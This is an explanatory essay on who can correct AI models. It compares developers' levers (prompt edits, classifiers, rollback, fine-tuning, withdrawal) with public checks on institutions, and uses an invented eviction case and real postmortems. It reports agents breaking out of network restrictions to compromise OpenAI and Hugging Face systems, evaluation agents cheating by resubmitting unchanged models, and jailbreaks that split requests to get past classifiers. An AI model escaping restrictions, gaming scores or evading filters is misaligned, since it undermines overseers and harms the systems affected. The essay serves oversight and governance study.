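# Who can correct an AI model: private control of retraining, rollback and withdrawal compared with public control of institutions

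## What can be corrected, and by whom

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can usually restore last week's version within days. Nobody can restore last year's ministry in the same way, because a ministry consists of people, statutes, budgets and habits, and no copy of its earlier state exists. Since then, officials have left, the legislature may have rewritten their powers, and citizens have arranged their affairs around the ministry's decisions. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a theoretical paper on what being in control means, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note that later generations inherit a government's departments ready-made and can often adjust them only slightly.

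Citizens who want a ministry to change can sue, complain to an ombudsman (an official who investigates grievances against the state) or vote against the government, and a court or a new parliament can then force the change. An AI model is easier to change than a ministry, but the power to change it lies first with the developer, the company that trained and holds the model, which may have commercial reasons not to. What anyone else can do to get the model changed depends on the country, the contract and how the developer released it.

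### Models, weights and versions

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are files of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly a model's small processing units act on one another, and together they determine how the model responds to an input. Software, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It repeatedly runs the model on examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output misses its target.

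*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training trains the model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with feedback that rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After release, developers often revise the model by continuing post-training, which avoids paying for pre-training again.

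A fault in an AI model can rarely be fixed by deleting a line of code. The developer has to train the model further, add controls outside it, or return to older weights. Each saved set of weights that enters service is called a version, and the developer can return to it because it stays unchanged for as long as the file is kept. A ministry also keeps records of how it used to work, but they can't be run as old weights can.

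Users normally interact with a system, which combines one or more models with other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The distinction matters for correction because a developer can alter the product's behaviour by changing a filter or the standing instructions, without changing the model's weights.

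Where the weights are stored matters even more. A hosted model's weights stay on the servers of the developer or of a cloud host, a company that runs other companies' models in its own data centres. Users send requests to those servers over the internet, so a change there reaches all of them at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on such releases, adds that recipients can also modify what they download. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of the leading closed models combine interventions in training with classifiers, which screen content automatically, and enforcement of acceptable-use rules. Screening and enforcement work only if requests pass through a machine the developer controls. Someone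 who runs a downloaded copy at home can leave out the screening, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

### Technical and social correctability

Technical correctability is the ability of whoever holds a model to change or stop its behaviour. Correction levers are the means of doing this. They include retraining, filters, new instructions, rollback (returning to an earlier version) and withdrawal (ending access for some or all users).

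Social correctability exists where people outside the developer can start a procedure that ends in a binding correction. The developer's own safety team does not provide it, however conscientious the team is. Open letters and complaint forms do not provide it either, because the company can ignore them. Public anger sometimes leads a company to make a correction, which may be a good one, but the company remains free to refuse the next time.

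In an invented case, a company hosts a model that housing associations use to answer tenants' questions. After an update in March, the model tells tenants that they have 28 days to contest an eviction notice, when the law gives them 14. A legal-aid worker sees several clients miss the deadline, works out why, and writes to the company. The company still has the February version, which gave the right answer, and an engineer could restore it in an afternoon. The company replies that tenants rate the new version more highly and that it will look into the matter in the autumn. No regulator in this imaginary country has authority over such models, no court can order a change of version, and the contract with the housing associations lets the company choose the version. The model has complete technical correctability but no social correctability, and that would still be true if the company relented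 next week, because nobody outside the company could have required the correction.

People can also have a right to stop an AI system that is of little use to them because they cannot do without the service. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on national control over AI and on how institutions learn, imagines a hospital whose oversight committee can order an AI system suspended, although the hospital has no safe way to keep the service going without it. Tran contrasts this with a hospital that could easily switch suppliers, but where no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint.

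Tran calls the missing link between complaint and decision "authoritative corrigibility". It requires a route for recording evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned answer that others can review, and the practical power to carry out that answer. An advisory panel whose findings never reach the people in charge of contracts does not meet this requirement. An authority that examines a complaint and decides to keep the system may meet it, provided that it documents its reasons and can reopen the decision. Social correctability likewise cannot mean that complainants always win. Tran's concept is wider than social correctability in one respect, because the responsible authority may sit within an organisation's own management. It is so far only a concept, since Tran found that published indicators largely do not measure how correction works in practice.

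*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on who holds the power to halt the most advanced AI systems, draws a closely related distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Institutional control depends on technical control, because an official's shutdown order has no effect if no engineer can carry it out. Technical control in turn protects little unless somebody decides to use it.

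What Rosenbacke and colleagues call technical control is close to technical correctability. Their institutional control differs from social correctability because it can rest entirely with people inside the organisation. A developer with an independent-minded safety chief who can halt any release has a degree of institutional control, but the legal-aid worker in the invented case would gain nothing from it unless her complaint could oblige that chief to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask separately who within the organisation can say no and what an outside checker can do when it disagrees with the organisation. They write that, for most AI laboratories, an outsider can today ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

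### The five steps of a correction

Chin and colleagues offer a general account of control that helps to analyse a correction. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about by themselves and to reach them reliably. Pursuing a goal in a changing world requires a repeating loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. Each new round of sensing includes measuring what the last intervention did. A thermostat works this way, and in their view so do companies and states. Control also requires that the goals remain open to revision, that the available responses be strong and quick enough for the disturbances that occur, and that the parts of the organisation not work against each other.

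A thermostat has one owner, so nobody has to petition it. Once the people who suffer from a fault and the people who can mend it are different, the loop needs an additional link, the demand. A correction then has five steps:

| Step | Hosted AI model | Public agency |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the fault | The developer's staff, from logs and internal tests; users and outside researchers, mostly from the model's answers | People whom a decision affects, agency staff, auditors, journalists with access to public records |
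| Someone may demand a change | Managers inside the developer; customers, as far as their contract allows; others only where a law gives them standing | Claimants in court, complainants to an ombudsman, members of the legislature |
| Someone decides | The developer's management, unless a law or contract gives an outsider the last word | A court, a minister, the legislature, or voters at an election |
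| Someone carries it out | The developer's engineers, or the cloud host's for the copies it serves | The agency's own officials, perhaps under new leadership or with a smaller budget |
| Someone checks the result | The developer; outsiders as far as they can test the model themselves | The court or ombudsman that took up the case, auditors, the press, voters |

Problems with AI models are hard to detect even for a developer with full access to its own systems, and harder for outsiders, who have no logs. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools) got around network restrictions during training and security evaluations inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The agents compromised some systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a United Nations scientific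 panel, point out that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. The researchers treat this as a single case and do not generalise from it.

The people who know about a fault may be unable to do anything about it. Tran gives the example of corporate AI-ethics staff, who may recognise a risk, have no power to decide what happens, and suffer personally for raising it. Trade secrecy keeps other evidence from critics. Many states have, over a long time, built ways around these obstacles for public agencies. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older mechanisms, including Sweden's 1766 law giving citizens a right to read the state's papers and the Swedish ombudsman, an office that dates from 1809. Access to records helps people detect faults, and the ombudsman gives citizens somewhere outside the agency to bring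 a demand.

The widest difference is in who decides on a correction. For a hosted model, the same company ordinarily makes the decision, carries it out and checks the result, and it has also done much of the detecting. A public agency is subject to decisions by people who do not work for it. A jury can refuse the state a conviction, and a parliament can refuse it money. Some checks on public power are only advisory. Sweden's Lagrådet, a council of senior judges, publishes its opinion on whether a bill is legally sound before parliament votes. It cannot block the bill, but a government that proceeds must do so with the judges' opinion printed beside its proposal.

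A developer can carry out a correction more directly than those who oversee a public agency can. Its engineers load another file or change a setting, and the change takes effect on the servers. An agency consists of people with aims of their own, so it has to be steered indirectly. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery company, which sets routes, rules and bonuses and relies on its drivers to respond. A court that rules against an agency similarly relies on officials, who may misread the judgment, delay it or comply in form only.

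Checking often gets the least attention, although Chin and colleagues treat it as a necessary part of the loop. In the invented case, the legal-aid worker could do some of the checking herself by asking the restored model the question about eviction notices. But she could not tell from one right answer whether the model still got it wrong when the question was worded differently, or whether the older version had brought back a problem that the March update had fixed. The developer can find out, but it also has an interest in declaring the matter closed.

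Speed matters at all five steps. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures the room once a year. Each part of it may work perfectly, but the room still freezes. They apply the same reasoning to democracies, which can correct their own mistakes only if they hold elections often enough and have some way to remove a leader between them.

### When a power to stop counts as real

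Anyone can draw up a chart that assigns each step to somebody, so Rosenbacke and colleagues set conditions for believing one. A laboratory that claims to have its systems under control should name the person who owns the decision, give the arrangement's start date, and publish a number that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The researchers call a stop authority without use or test "a claim, not a fact", so the laboratory should also point to a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else admit that neither has happened.

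The power to correct an AI model is unproven until it is used, whether a developer or a regulator holds it. This applies to a developer that promises to restore an earlier version within the hour but has never done so with real users on the line, and to a regulator that has never ordered a model offline, whatever its statute provides. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse. FINMA had voiced concerns about the bank for years and had used many of those powers, though never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Chin and colleagues illustrate the difference between having a power and using it with a heater that is powerful enough for a blizzard but whose settings never let it run at full power.

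A power that is never used may still be working well. A company that believes an order will follow may give way at the first warning, so no order ever appears in the record. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this mechanism, which they take from the theory of responsive regulation, and so do not treat the number of stops as a score. Many stops may point to a vigilant supervisor or to poor control earlier on. Tran also holds that an institution can keep a credible route to correction without an incident that calls for it. A drill can partly test an unused power. It shows that the switch works and that staff know where it is, but leaves open whether anyone would use it on a profitable product against the chief executive's wishes.

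*Who Can Say No?* argues for its conditions but does not test empirically whether they make AI systems safer. Its fifty mechanisms, from the jury to the carmaker's recall, are illustrations, and it warns that arrangements from other fields may not transfer to AI. It discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. Its immediate request is only that laboratories publish who holds which power, with contracts and then legislation to follow. Its finding that no laboratory has described an outsider with the power to stop it is based on what the laboratories have announced, and the paper does not survey the statutes and court remedies that may bind a developer regardless of its announcements.

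## How a developer changes, reverts or withdraws a model

When someone sends a question to a hosted model, the product first adds standing instructions to the message. Routing software then sends the text to a server running one version of the model. A filter may check the question, the answer or both. Changes to the instructions, routing or filter can take effect within hours, but they don't alter what the model learned in training. Changing the model's weights can remove a learned tendency, though it takes longer and sometimes produces new faults.

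### Instructions and filters

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model. To change it, an engineer rewrites a few lines, and new conversations run under the new wording. The edit needs no training and takes little work apart from testing. In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that an update had made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, too flattering. It changed the prompt that same night and began a rollback the next day, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

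Adding an instruction to a model's prompt suppresses a habit only while the instruction remains there. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff testing GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction against it. The company also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the habit back.

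A classifier, or content filter, takes more work to add than an instruction. The developer has to train it on examples of allowed and forbidden content, and it then uses computing power on every request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generated its examples from written rules. The company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing power used by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. In the newer system, a check that needs little computing power screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The newer system adds about 1% to the computing power used, and it refused 0.05% of harmless questions over a month of real traffic.

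Attackers got past earlier classifiers by splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in code words. Classifiers also only catch faults that rules can describe. A filter for dangerous chemistry would not help with the hypothetical housing model, because a sentence giving tenants 28 days to contest an eviction looks as harmless as one giving them 14.

### Going back to an earlier version

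Rollback depends on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If the developer keeps the old checkpoint running alongside the new one, the router can divide traffic between them. In an A/B test, a small share of users gets the new version, and the developer compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. In a staged rollout, the developer gradually increases that share. Engineers who see trouble early can move the first group back to the old version, which most users are still using. Rollback takes longer once everyone has moved. OpenAI took around 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

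An A/B test can miss a fault that users enjoy. The test before the April 2025 update had good results because the people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

A rollback also restores the old version's faults and loses the new version's improvements. *Beyond Learning* (2026), a paper on repairing models without further training, seeks an alternative for regressions, where the new version does worse on a task that the old one handled reliably. More training could restore the lost ability but is too slow for a rapid recovery. The paper instead investigates transplanting parts of a model to recover the ability while keeping most of the update. This approach assumes that performance on a given task depends mostly on a few inner layers.

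### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a limited set of examples, and it can work quickly. In an experiment reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers deliberately spoiled a copy of GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The copy then also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Training it for 35 steps on secure code cut the rate of such answers to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%.

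The repair was less complete than those rates suggest. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The copy trained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the copy trained on secure code, so the health advice may have suppressed the wider misbehaviour without reversing the original damage. The paper warns against assuming that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misbehaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models recovered similarly quickly, within about 40 examples, but that harmful data could make a repaired model misbehave again.

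Fine-tuning can also move a fault somewhere else. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that training on documents can link two behaviours of the same character, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two models to improve their fit with the five demographic groups each had matched worst, and found no statistically significant harm on average across 58 other groups. A developer that checked only this average would have missed differences between countries. For one of the models, Bielik, the five worst-matched groups were all American before the fine-tuning and all elderly Chinese groups afterwards.

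Retraining repeats a larger part of the training with different data or rewards. In the goblin case, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit had spread to responses without the personality, and some of these may have gone back into training as examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it needed the instruction in Codex. A correction made by retraining may therefore reach users only with a later model. OpenAI issued five major post-training updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but correcting a fault from pre-training could require repeating that stage too.

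A developer can withdraw a model without diagnosing its faults. Once the developer stops sending requests to the model, no fault in the hosted copies can reach users. But users also lose everything the model did well, customers have to rebuild whatever depended on it, and the developer may lose revenue. A developer can instead withdraw a single feature. When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, mentions of goblins fell in one version of GPT-5.4. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which had never offered the personality, because the tendency was by then in the weights.

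| Lever | What the developer does | Time | Main cost | Faults it suits | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Rewrites the standing instructions | Hours, plus testing | Possible loss of quality elsewhere | Tone, length, simple habits | Learned tendencies, which return without the instruction |
| Classifier | Adds or tightens a filter | Immediate once built; building it takes training and tests | Computing on every request; some wrongful refusals | Content that rules can describe | Plausible errors; disguised requests |
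| Rollback | Routes traffic to an older checkpoint | About a day for GPT-4o | Loss of the update's improvements | Faults that arrived with an update | Faults the older version shares |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on selected examples | Under an hour of computing for a small model; days with search and testing | Examples, computing, checks for side effects | Known faults that tests can measure | Faults without a test; faults it shifts to other users |
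| Retraining | Repeats part of the training with new data or rewards | Weeks to months, or the next model | Computing and staff time; for a full restart, the price of a new model | Causes in the data or rewards | Causes nobody has found |
| Withdrawal | Stops serving the model | Almost at once, if customers get no notice | Loss of the service and its revenue | Any fault in a hosted copy | Faults in downloaded copies or in successor models |

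### Finding the fault

The times in the table start when the developer knows what to change. Two Anthropic postmortems, reports that engineers write after a failure, show how long it can take to find that out. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in several Claude models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers the coding tool Claude Code and two related products.

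| Fault | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent some requests to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray foreign characters and code errors in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Software bug that sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
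| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

None of these six faults was in the weights, so loading an older version of the model would not have fixed them. The engineers had to find and reverse changes in the surrounding software.

Users started complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Engineers did not immediately connect the surge in complaints with this change.

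Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. The dropped-word bug was especially hard to find. In December 2024, engineers had installed a workaround for a related error, and in August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which came and went depending on unrelated operations and whether debugging tools were running.

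A fix then has to reach every platform that serves the model. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September, but the rollout took until 16 September on its own platform and Google's cloud, and until as late as 18 September on Amazon's. The company marked the incident resolved on 17 September in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025).

The faults of 2026 got through more checks. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and the engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The prompt line passed several weeks of internal testing. When engineers later removed lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed that this line had lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic has since promised wider testing of every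 prompt change in Claude Code. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also plans gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users.

The longest-lasting fault of the six was a deliberate choice. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. It announced the change inside the product, and users soon objected that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company first tried to make the setting easier to find, and restored the higher default only after five weeks. In both years' accounts, which it wrote itself, Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it find the faults. But those users could only supply evidence, and Anthropic decided when there was enough to act on.

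### How far deliberate repair works

If every available version has the same fault, rolling back will not remove it, and engineers have to train it out. AI agents can now do some of this work. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026, *A3*) describe an agent that reduced sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak with minimal human intervention. In a larger test in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) set agents to work on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and claims that a source does not support.

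For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The agents could not see the test questions, and the rules forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model. The score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

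share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

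According to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked or held a fellowship, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

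Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that the humans addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours the agents. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores.

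In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of that model's safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

These results apply to faults that someone has already identified and can measure. An automated researcher could work on the wrong eviction deadline only after somebody had noticed the error and built a test for it. The paper's title makes a narrower claim than the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues warn that benchmarks only approximate behaviour in real use and that the repairs may have damaged abilities they did not measure. They did not test whether a repair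 survives extensive further training.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the methods that the study reported came from detected cheating. But the cheating monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, and might share their blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious version of this problem. Where good work is hard to judge, agents and human reviewers may overlook the same systematic errors, and the developer could then wrongly believe that it has fixed a model. Chen and colleagues chose failures with fixed benchmarks partly to reduce that danger.

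### What no lever undoes

Changing, reverting or withdrawing a model affects only what it does from then on. In the invented case, restoring the February version would give the next tenant the right deadline, but tenants who had already missed theirs would still face eviction. Rolling back the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems would not have secured those systems again. Code that a programmer accepted from Claude Code during the faulty weeks of 2026 stays in the customer's software until someone reviews it. Anthropic reset its subscribers' usage limits, which gave them more use of the tool but did not repair any code.

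Putting such things right requires work outside the model, such as a court reopening an eviction case or a company checking decisions it based on bad advice. Someone first has to find the people affected. The privacy controls that kept Anthropic's engineers from reading faulty conversations would also make it hard to trace everyone who received a wrong answer, and many of them may not know it was wrong.

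## Why a developer may not correct its own model

When Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, the decline mostly hurt Anthropic's own customers, who could complain and cancel. The tenants in the hypothetical housing case have no such leverage, because they pay the developer nothing and few of them know which company's model answered their question. Even if both faults are equally easy to fix, the developer loses more by leaving its customers dissatisfied than by leaving the tenants misinformed.

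### The incentive gap

A small model shows how this affects the decision to correct. Let H be the harm to others that a correction would avoid, measured in money. Let s be the share of H that returns to the firm, because it has to pay compensation or because people stop trusting its products. Let C be what the correction costs the firm in lost use, lost revenue and ground given up to rivals. A firm that looks only at its own accounts corrects when

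sH > C

An impartial judge who counts the same costs, but all of the harm, corrects when

H > C

When C is larger than sH but smaller than H, the correction would do more good than it costs, but the firm has no financial reason to make it.

Suppose the wrong eviction deadline will cost tenants $10 million over the coming year. Restoring the February version would cost the developer $4 million, because some housing associations would cancel. There is a 40% chance that someone will trace the harm to the developer, which would then bear half the cost, so s is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The developer expects to lose $2 million by leaving the fault and $4 million by fixing it, so it leaves the fault. The table varies these invented numbers, in millions of dollars.

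| Situation | H | s | sH | C | Firm corrects? | Judge corrects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | No | Yes |
| A new law makes the developer pay in full and opens its logs to tenants' lawyers | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Same law, but a rival is ready to take the contracts | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Same law, and the rival must fix the same fault | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

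Liability raises s, and raises it more when the payment is larger or more likely. Competition raises C, because customers who dislike a correction can move to a supplier that still offers the old behaviour. A duty that binds every supplier removes this extra cost.

Letting the judge count the same costs as the firm favors the firm. In the third case, $3 million of C is revenue that moves to a rival, so society does not lose it. But users who liked the newer version may lose something that never appeared in the developer's revenue. The value of s can also exceed 1. If a scandal over a minor fault would cost a firm more than the fault costs everyone else, the firm may withdraw a useful model that the judge would have kept.

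H can depend on what rivals do. Correcting the eviction deadline removes that error from the developer's product whatever other companies sell. But if the developer halts work on a dangerous capability, another company may develop it anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a laboratory that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. An impartial judge might therefore reject a pause by one company but favour the same pause by all of them.

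### Motives outside the model

Some employees want corrections that would not be justified on financial grounds. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he called a race towards self-improving systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's tests of whether safety training holds up, stayed, but put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. A company that needs such employees has a reason to listen to them that the model does not include.

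Business customers may also value caution enough to pay for it. A correction can then win contracts, which lowers C and could make it negative. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company's strategy since its founding has been to make AI companies compete on safety. He also concedes that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom.

Fear of regulation gives a firm a reason to act before the law requires it to. After the break-in at Hugging Face, 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But legal exposure can also lead a company to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026),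 a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compared it with the company's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. In the older document, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields. The newer one omits this promise, and it is the only one of the two that OpenAI can face penalties for breaching under the Californian law.

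### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A public pledge can narrow the incentive gap, because a company that breaks it loses trust. Anthropic made one in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy committed the company to stricter safeguards if, for example, a model became capable enough to help make dangerous weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

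Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. In terms of the model, Anthropic did not know H, and this uncertainty weakened its case to other companies and governments.

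Cost was another reason. Anthropic had introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, but it feared that no company could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The political climate had also turned against regulation, so Anthropic could not count on a law to bind its rivals. It considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this because it went against the policy's purpose.

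Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress on them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. It also publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances.

This conduct fits the model, since Anthropic kept the safeguards it could afford and gave up a promise that might have become very expensive. It also fits the more favourable reading that a pause by one company would have prevented little harm. The evidence can't show which reading is right, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels.

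Anthropic's supporters and critics disagree about how firm the promise ever was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, says that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the promise was binding. In a comment on the post, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now relies on arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable.

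In April, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic 2026, version log). Any developer has that freedom, but the old pledge was valuable because outsiders could tell from it in advance when the company ought to pause.

### Calls to slow down together

Seven months after Anthropic withdrew the pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

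Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not propose to halt training. The first of his three steps gives such evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed itself to this step. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Coordination would remove the part of C that comes from losing ground to rivals, and Amodei argues that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He acknowledges that some forms of it face legal obstacles and need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants companies to begin before legislation, because passing laws takes time. It also reports his condition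 that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from release. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but left the details open.

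Embedded evaluators could raise s, since a company has more to lose from ignoring a fault that an outsider has seen and may report, but they could not order a correction. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues find three features of bank supervision that Anthropic's plan does not provide for: the bank does not pay its supervisor, the supervisor has a known series of steps from a question to an order, and at the last step the supervisor can freeze a product.

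Meanwhile, the companies' financial commitments made slowing down more expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic had also confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible share offering, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A company that wants to slow down but cannot afford to do so alone would ask for such coordination, so these commitments do not show that the leaders were insincere. Some companies did bear the cost of pausing or shelving a release in 2026, so the simple firm in the model does not describe all of their conduct.

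### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

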